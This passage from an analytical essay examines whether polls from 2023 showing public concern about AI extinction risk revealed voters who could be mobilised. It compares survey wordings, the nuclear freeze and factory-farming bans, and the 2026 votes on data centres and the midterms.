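The share rose from 6.9% in the first survey to 12.3% in the second, a little more than chance would be likely to produce in samples of this size. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT became famous and the pause letter made the news. However, the first survey also recruited Dutch participants, which may explain part of the difference. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes the change as growth of 178%, but the later figure is 178% of the earlier one, an increase of 78%.

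In the spring of 2023, about seven in eight participants did not name AI even when a pollster asked them for three ways humanity might end. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Paper Summary*, a reader guessed that films had already made most people aware of the danger from robots. The reply was that more than 90% of participants had mentioned no such danger, and had typically named climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic.

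Both early studies also tested the effect of media coverage. For each article or video about extinction from AI, 50 participants answered the question, read or watched the item, and answered again. In the first study, the share who then named AI for the first time or ranked it higher averaged 40% and ranged from 26% to 64%. In the April 2023 study, it ranged from about 30% for two Fox News items to 52% for one from The Economist.

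These increases are not surprising, because people who have just read an article about AI ending humanity, and are then asked what might end humanity, can tell what answer the researcher has in mind. The Observatory gave no group an unrelated article for comparison and did not contact participants again to see whether the effect lasted. With 50 people per item, the margin of error on a figure near 50% is about 14 points, so the ranking of news outlets means little. One of the April items, an article Barten had co-written for Time, was among the least effective at raising people's estimates of the risk.

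The rise to 34% is much harder to dismiss, because those participants hadn't read an article for the study beforehand. But the samples came from Prolific, and the Observatory doesn't say that it weighted them to resemble the country. A commenter on the first study warned that Prolific's members were unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In YouGov's figures, concern about extinction rose mainly among liberals, so such a sample would exaggerate a national increase.

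Another comparison suggests that the participants were not typical. In YouGov's poll of August 2025, 16% picked AI from a list as one of the three most likely causes of extinction. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's participants named it without being shown a list. People usually choose an answer more often when they can see it, so the Observatory's figure should have been lower.

In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Barten called the method rough, said that some participants didn't take the questions seriously, and doubted that the 24% meant much by itself. The post's title omits these caveats. His claim that awareness was rising is better supported than any single percentage, because the group used the same question and the same source of participants each time.

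While the Observatory's figure rose from 12% to 34%, Gallup's stayed at 1% or less. Many more people seem to have learned to associate AI with extinction, but the share who regard AI as the country's most important problem has barely changed.

### Whether the open question is unfair to distant risks

Gallup's question puts slow or distant dangers at a disadvantage. People asked to name the most important problem think of what is hurting or angering them this month, and giving one answer tends to keep them from giving others. A low figure for AI may therefore mean only that something else came to mind first.

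Climate change is a good test of this defence because it has had a large political movement behind it for decades. In Pew Research Center's *Inflation, Health Costs, Partisan Cooperation Among the Nation's Top Problems* (2023), 64% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans called it a very big problem when the pollster named it. But in every month from April to September 2026, only 1% of Gallup's respondents named the environment, pollution or climate change. That 1% is not good evidence that American voters are indifferent to the climate.

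Other dangers also worry many people when a pollster names them, but few people bring them up unprompted. In April 2023, YouGov found that 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 53% about a pandemic doing so. In Gallup's July 2026 survey, 2% named war in general or the fear of it, and fewer than 0.5% named diseases.

Crowding out also has a measurable effect. In December 2023, the Associated Press and NORC asked adults for up to five issues they wanted the government to work on, and 76% named something to do with the economy, according to PBS's *U.S. adults across racial groups agree the economy is a top priority*. That month, 32% of Gallup's respondents named an economic problem. Gallup also accepts more than one answer, but few people give several, and in July 2026 the answers added up to only 133%. The two questions differ in other ways, but asking for up to five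 issues probably explains much of the gap.

A figure of 1% or less in Gallup's question can't prove that an issue has no political weight, because other issues can crowd it out. But that doesn't explain why AI also did poorly in polls where this couldn't happen. Respondents to the Axios poll could call all 15 items top priorities, and only 27% gave regulating AI that rating. Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry over AI without mentioning any other issue, and only 8% said they worried a lot.

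The comparison with climate change also works against AI in some ways.

| Measure | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned (Fox News, May 2023) | 56% | 56% |
| Among the three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov, August 2025) | 16% | 34% |
| Most important problem (Gallup, July 2026) | below 0.5% | 1% |
| Most important problem (Gallup, September 2026) | 1% | 1% |

Gallup's figures in the last column include pollution and the environment, and its figures for AI include other technology. AI and climate change look nearly equal on the first and last rows, but the totals don't show the difference in who was concerned. In the Fox News poll, 79% of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about climate change, against 56% of all voters, so a politician who neglected it risked losing support among Democrats especially. Concern about AI was less concentrated in 2023,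 and was highest among women, nonwhite voters and people over 65. Growing concern among liberals suggests that this may be changing.

An issue that matters little to voters can also become important to them suddenly. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compared AI with abortion. He said polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. He expects the dangers of AI to remain theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. Extinction would leave no voters to react, but a smaller disaster or a wave of lost jobs could make AI matter to them just as suddenly.

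### Giving something up

The strongest measure would be how much people were willing to pay to have AI slowed, paused or regulated, but there is almost no evidence on this from 2023, because pollsters asked only whether people wanted these policies. The closest question seems to have been one that Public First asked in March 2023, about a new tax on the use of AI models. According to AI Impacts' list of polls, 33% thought the tax was a good idea and 35% thought it was a bad one.

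Even this was a weak test, because most Americans had never used a chatbot and could reasonably have expected somebody else to pay the tax. Others may have liked it as a way to raise money from technology companies, whatever they thought of the risks. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May made it clear that companies would pay, and 62% agreed that those replacing workers with AI should face a penalty. The agree/disagree format probably raised that figure, and the question was about jobs, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

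A better question would have included a personal sacrifice, such as a higher monthly bill or a longer wait for a new medicine, and varied its size at random between respondents. If support for a pause had stayed strong as the sacrifice grew, that would have shown that people's concern was much more than an offhand answer.

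## Whether the polls revealed voters who could be mobilised

Hardly any Americans in 2023 named AI as the country's most important problem, but politicians can lose elections over issues that voters weren't thinking about a year earlier. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), the political scientist V. O. Key used the term latent opinion for views that people would hold or act on if events or a campaign drew their attention to a subject. He argued that politicians worry about it more than any other kind of opinion. A senator voting on an obscure pension bill, for example, has to consider what voters will think after an opponent has spent a month attacking her vote on television, even if few of them have heard of the bill today.

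In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argues that legislators consider whether someone could make inattentive voters notice an issue, and whether those voters could trace the harm to a particular vote in Congress. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains why a large majority may not last. People answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind, and they pick up many of these from politicians, experts and the news. When nearly all of those messages favour one side, most people do too. Once leaders of the two parties take opposite sides, their followers tend to divide as well.

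On this view, voters who could be mobilised in support of slowing AI are people who would give much the same answer months later, keep their view after hearing good arguments against it, and act on it when they had the chance. The pollsters behind the four famous figures of 2023 interviewed each sample once and only asked questions, so they could not test whether people's views were steady or whether they would act.

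### The case advocates made in 2023

The AI Policy Institute came closest to claiming that the polls revealed voters who could be mobilised. Its launch release reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Its director, Daniel Colson, contrasted this consensus with the polarization on nearly every other issue. The institute argued that politicians were "incentivized" to support a slowdown because a strong majority of voters wanted one. It conceded that AI was "less salient" than other topics, which it attributed to the technology's having had only moderate effects so far.

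The argument from latent opinion is that if AI's effects grew, voters would pay more attention, and since they already leaned towards caution, a politician who had acted early would benefit. The polls gave this argument some support. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more for every wording of the question in 2023, and a candidate of either party could favour caution without offending most of her own side.

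A majority gives politicians little incentive unless some of its members will change their votes over the issue. Suppose 72% of voters want AI slowed and 2% of them would switch candidates over it, while 12% want it sped up and 15% of them would switch. About 1.4% of the electorate would then switch for a slowdown and 1.8% for a speed-up, so a candidate who wanted only to win would side with the minority. The institute's polls measured the size of the two groups but not how many people in each would switch.

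Agreement between the parties also has drawbacks as well as benefits for mobilising voters. If Democratic and Republican voters are equally worried, a Democrat who promises to slow AI gains no advantage over a Republican who promises the same. In Zaller's account, the lack of a partisan gap in 2023 may have meant only that party leaders had not yet taken sides. The later rise in concern about extinction among liberals but not conservatives is consistent with this explanation.

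### Reasons to doubt it

The polls may not have revealed voters who could be mobilised, because many people's fear of extinction seems to have been loosely held and few pollsters asked respondents to accept a trade-off. Rethink Priorities thought in 2023 that more extreme proposals might have "little mass appeal", but a real majority could still have favoured moderate regulation.

Most respondents had also heard little from the other side. The best evidence of how hearing more might change their views comes from a poll the institute ran with a critic of California's Senate Bill 1047. Supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 15 as respondents read more from both camps. Supporters still led, which suggests something between a firm conviction and an answer made up on the spot.

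Researchers have also compared what people say about AI with what they do. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. Respondents could then choose one of three petitions to support, and at the end of the survey they could click through to Change.org to sign it.

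About 43% said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one, so about 1% of the whole sample signed the pessimistic petition. The pessimistic political message raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, but the optimistic and balanced messages lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points. The researchers concluded that politicizing AI reduced people's readiness to act.

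The petitions concerned jobs and the economy, which worry people more in daily life than extinction does, so a petition about extinction might well have done worse. On the other hand, leaving a survey to sign something takes effort, and the researchers offered no petitions on other subjects for comparison, so one in 14 may be normal. They point out that if 3% of the American public signed, that would be 6.8 million signatures, though this assumes people would sign as readily without a survey that had just shown them the link.

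### The ban on factory farming

Critics of the AI polls often compared them with surveys about farm animals. In 2017 the Sentience Institute found that 49% of US adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses, though nearly all Americans eat meat. Sceptical researchers at Oklahoma State University repeated the slaughterhouse question and also got 47%. When asked, most supporters of the ban said they had not realised that they would be unable to eat meat without slaughterhouses. When Rethink Priorities tried to replicate the animal-farming results, it found support close to 15%.

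Voters have since voted on similar proposals. In November 2024, about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, a farming area north of San Francisco, rejected a measure to phase out large animal farms. On the same day, about 64% of voters in Denver rejected a ban on slaughterhouses. Berkeley, which had no factory farms, banned them. Milder measures have done much better. In 2016, 78% of Massachusetts voters approved minimum space requirements for farm animals, and in 2018, 63% of Californian voters approved a similar law.

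The surveys had some value, since many Americans do dislike the way farms treat animals and voted for larger cages when a measure proposed them. The surveys were wrong about the ban because respondents hadn't considered what it would take away from them or their neighbours.

A researcher at Rethink Priorities accepted that people may agree with an idea without actively supporting a policy, but argued that this gap should be smaller for AI than for factory farming. People who eat meat would lose something they use every day if factory farming ended, whereas most respondents would lose little from a pause in AI development. Meat eaters may also be embarrassed to defend factory farming, which would inflate support for a ban. Rethink Priorities' brief check had found no sign that embarrassment distorted people's answers about AI.

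This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. In September 2026, Boudreau reported in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that most Americans said they used AI at least once a day. A pause on new systems would let them keep the old ones, but a daily user has more reason to want the next version than someone who has never tried a chatbot. The reply also doesn't show that anyone cares much about a pause, only why one might be popular. Similarly, Berkeley's voters could ban factory farms without giving anything up, so their vote is weak evidence of how they would have voted in Sonoma.

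### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is a closer parallel, because it also proposed halting a technology that might destroy humanity. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. By 1982, polls showed that about 70% of Americans supported a freeze. Support fell sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or end up ahead.

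Supporters of the nuclear freeze soon had chances to act, unlike supporters of an AI pause in 2023. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the arms race. That autumn, the freeze won in nine of the ten states that held non-binding votes on it. In Wisconsin about three-quarters of voters backed it, close to the national polls. In California, where opponents campaigned hard, it won only 52%.

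The presidential election two years later was a harder test of support for the freeze. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and his Democratic challenger, Walter Mondale, supported it. Reagan won 59% of the vote and 49 states, though polls at the time still showed roughly three-quarters of Americans in favour of a freeze. If voters held the same views on the freeze as the public, at least 34% of voters supported it and still voted for Reagan, which is more than half of his voters.

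The freeze movement therefore had demonstrators, local organisations and majorities at the ballot box, but it still didn't decide a presidential election. It did have some influence on politicians. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, and some historians credit the movement with pushing Reagan towards arms talks. A group of voters can worry politicians without being large enough to defeat them. But the freeze movement had much more than support in polls, and nothing on its scale followed the pause letter.

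### Votes on data centres

By November 2026 there were actual votes to examine, on local measures about data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. According to Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), voters in ten states decided 47 of these measures on 3 November. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Other counts differ slightly. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), that side won all but two of 41 measures. Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), a guide to the groups trying to shape AI policy, also counts 41 measures but only one exception.

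Voters have mobilised against data centres, which were "a practical non-issue" as late as 2025, in Reason's words. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. In November, three surveys of voters each found about three-quarters opposed. The answers were steady, and people acted on them. Local ballot results were also close to the national polls, but this is partly luck, because the measures reached the ballot mostly in places where residents had already objected.

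The local measures also show how much the form of a question matters when people are actually voting. Lundry grouped them by type.

| What voters decided | Measures | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
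| Bans above a set size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on process that did not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, which set financial conditions for large data centres seeking tax breaks, passed with 87% of the vote. Voters were much more eager to reject a building they could picture than to approve a procedure. Much of AI policy consists of procedures such as licensing, audits and safety plans.

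### Electricity bills and fear of extinction

A voter who thought AI might kill everyone would have a good reason to vote against a data centre wherever it was built, since fewer data centres would mean slower AI progress. Lundry reports a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, who split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. At least 25% of these voters therefore opposed a data centre in their town without opposing data centres nationally, and fear of extinction can't explain that difference.

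A CNBC poll from October illustrates the same point among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% favoured a pause. Yet 40% opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home, so at least 13% opposed a nearby data centre without favouring a pause.

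When the polling firm TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. Harms from AI would include lost jobs and deepfakes, so the share worried chiefly about extinction must have been lower than 15%. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in hearing that voters are angry about their bills and not about AI. But other pollsters also found that voters worried most about bills. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill, and Reason, which defends data centres, likewise describes electricity prices as voters' main worry.

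Some of the anger was at politicians rather than the data centres. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centres themselves. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of 546 acres for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before.

### How much AI affected the midterm vote

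Voters' answers on whether any of this would change their vote for Congress depend heavily on how the pollster asked. The table shows the main results, most of them from Lundry.

| Source, 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, October, half the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres as a factor in the vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
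| TrueDot, October, other half | The same, asked only of those who first said there was any influence | 33% of everyone in this half |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres as a factor | About 25% "crucial" |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres as a factor | 23% "crucial" |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| TrueDot, October | Most important issue in the vote | 3% data centres |

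The most instructive experiment is TrueDot's, which split 1,952 registered voters at random, so the two halves should have held the same views. Asked directly how much data centres had influenced them, 57% of one half said "a lot" or "some". TrueDot first let the other half say that data centres had not influenced them at all, and only 33% of that half reported an influence. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so chance can't explain the 24-point gap. The direct question presupposed some influence, much as YouGov's extinction question in 2023 presupposed that AI could end the human race.

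If NBC's 56% was inflated in the same proportion, the better figure would be about a third. That is a rough guess, since the questions differ, but the order of issues in the exit poll also suggests a lower figure. In the exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

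NBC also asked about "AI and data centers" together, so its 56% combines people angry about a data center with people frightened of AI. Even if all 56% were frightened of AI, that would be very little evidence that they feared extinction.

Reason takes the opposite view of the 3%, pointing out that nobody would have named data centres as a top issue in 2024. It also argues that anger over data centres feeds the wider anger over prices, which would make the issue more important than its ranking suggests. Both points are fair. Small groups can also matter in close races, because each voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". Data centres would have decided that race only if about 2.5% of voters had switched because of them. That isn't absurd,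 since Ohio held 21 of the 47 local measures, but many of the people who felt most strongly would have voted Democratic anyway.

How Republicans voted is evidence against a large effect. In the CBS News exit polls, 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Like the freeze supporters who voted for Reagan, they gave other things more weight.

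### Candidates and money

Democrats did run on the issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had platforms with hard-line positions on data centres. According to a count by the news site Semafor, quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

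It is much harder to show that these advertisements won votes. Reason reports that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Candidates may have turned to the issue because they were already struggling. Reason suggests instead that Republicans may have adopted the same position, so voters couldn't use the issue to choose between candidates. If Reason is right, the broad agreement that advocates celebrated in 2023 made the issue less useful to any one candidate.

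Groups that wanted AI regulated spent $44.4 million through political action committees this time, by Gage's account, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million. The Public First network, which Anthropic funded, is the most useful to examine because its backers regard advanced AI as potentially catastrophic and it supported candidates of both parties. All four of the Democrats Gage lists won, including Scott Wiener, the author of Senate Bill 1047, but four of the five Republicans lost.

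If fear of AI catastrophe had moved many votes, the Republicans the network backed should have gained from it too. Their results were instead in line with their party's, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. A handful of races can't rule out a small effect, and Wiener's win in heavily Democratic San Francisco is weak evidence either way.

Two other groups, which attacked candidates friendly to the AI industry, reported that all 11 of their targets lost. Husted was on both lists, so ten candidates lost, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the national swing to the Democrats. The Center for AI Safety, which published the CAIS statement, would have liked to see AI decide elections, but its newsletter article *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) called it "unclear"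 how strongly AI had affected the results for Congress.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that cryptocurrency and AI committees had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. These losses show that the money couldn't overcome a bad year for Republicans, but not whether voters were punishing the industry.

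### What the 2026 votes imply about the 2023 answers

Fear of extinction was unusually well placed to affect the election. In mid-September, seven weeks before the vote, warnings that AI could kill everyone were national news. *In the interest of abundant neglect* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the New York Times as writing that anxiety about AI had "peaked in recent days". Two weeks later, the CNN story *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described parents wondering whether AI would end humanity before their children grew up. In the same month, Boudreau reported that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but still far behind the cost of living and jobs.

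Conditions for mobilising people over extinction were therefore much better in 2026 than in 2023. AI was far more capable, the warnings were louder, and sympathetic groups had tens of millions of dollars. If tens of millions of Americans had been ready to vote on the danger since 2023, some sign of it should have appeared beyond the opposition to data centres. The sources on the 2026 vote instead describe concerns about electricity bills, prices, corruption and local control. The 46% and the 76% do not appear to have been blocs of voters ready to be mobilised.

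The votes cannot show what people believed in 2023. The polls and the votes involved different people, AI changed rapidly in the three years between them, and someone who was sincerely afraid in 2023 may have grown used to the fear by 2026. Voters also rarely had a chance to vote on extinction. A measure on rezoning farmland was not about it, and when both candidates in a race say little about the danger, even a terrified voter cannot express her fear by choosing between them. In Arnold's terms, such voters could not trace the risk to a vote in Congress. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published four days before the election, reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Many of them might have voted that way on a ballot measure, as Californians narrowly did for the freeze, and still chosen their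 senator based on grocery prices.

The AI Policy Institute was partly right in 2023. It expected AI to matter more to voters once its effects grew, and politicians to respond, and both happened. But the effect voters noticed was data centres near their homes that might raise their electricity bills, which none of the four famous 2023 questions had mentioned. Perhaps people who were already uneasy about AI in 2023 later opposed data centres as a visible sign of it. The CNBC poll suggests that this is at best part of the explanation, since many of Trump's most loyal supporters opposed data centres but wanted AI research to continue.
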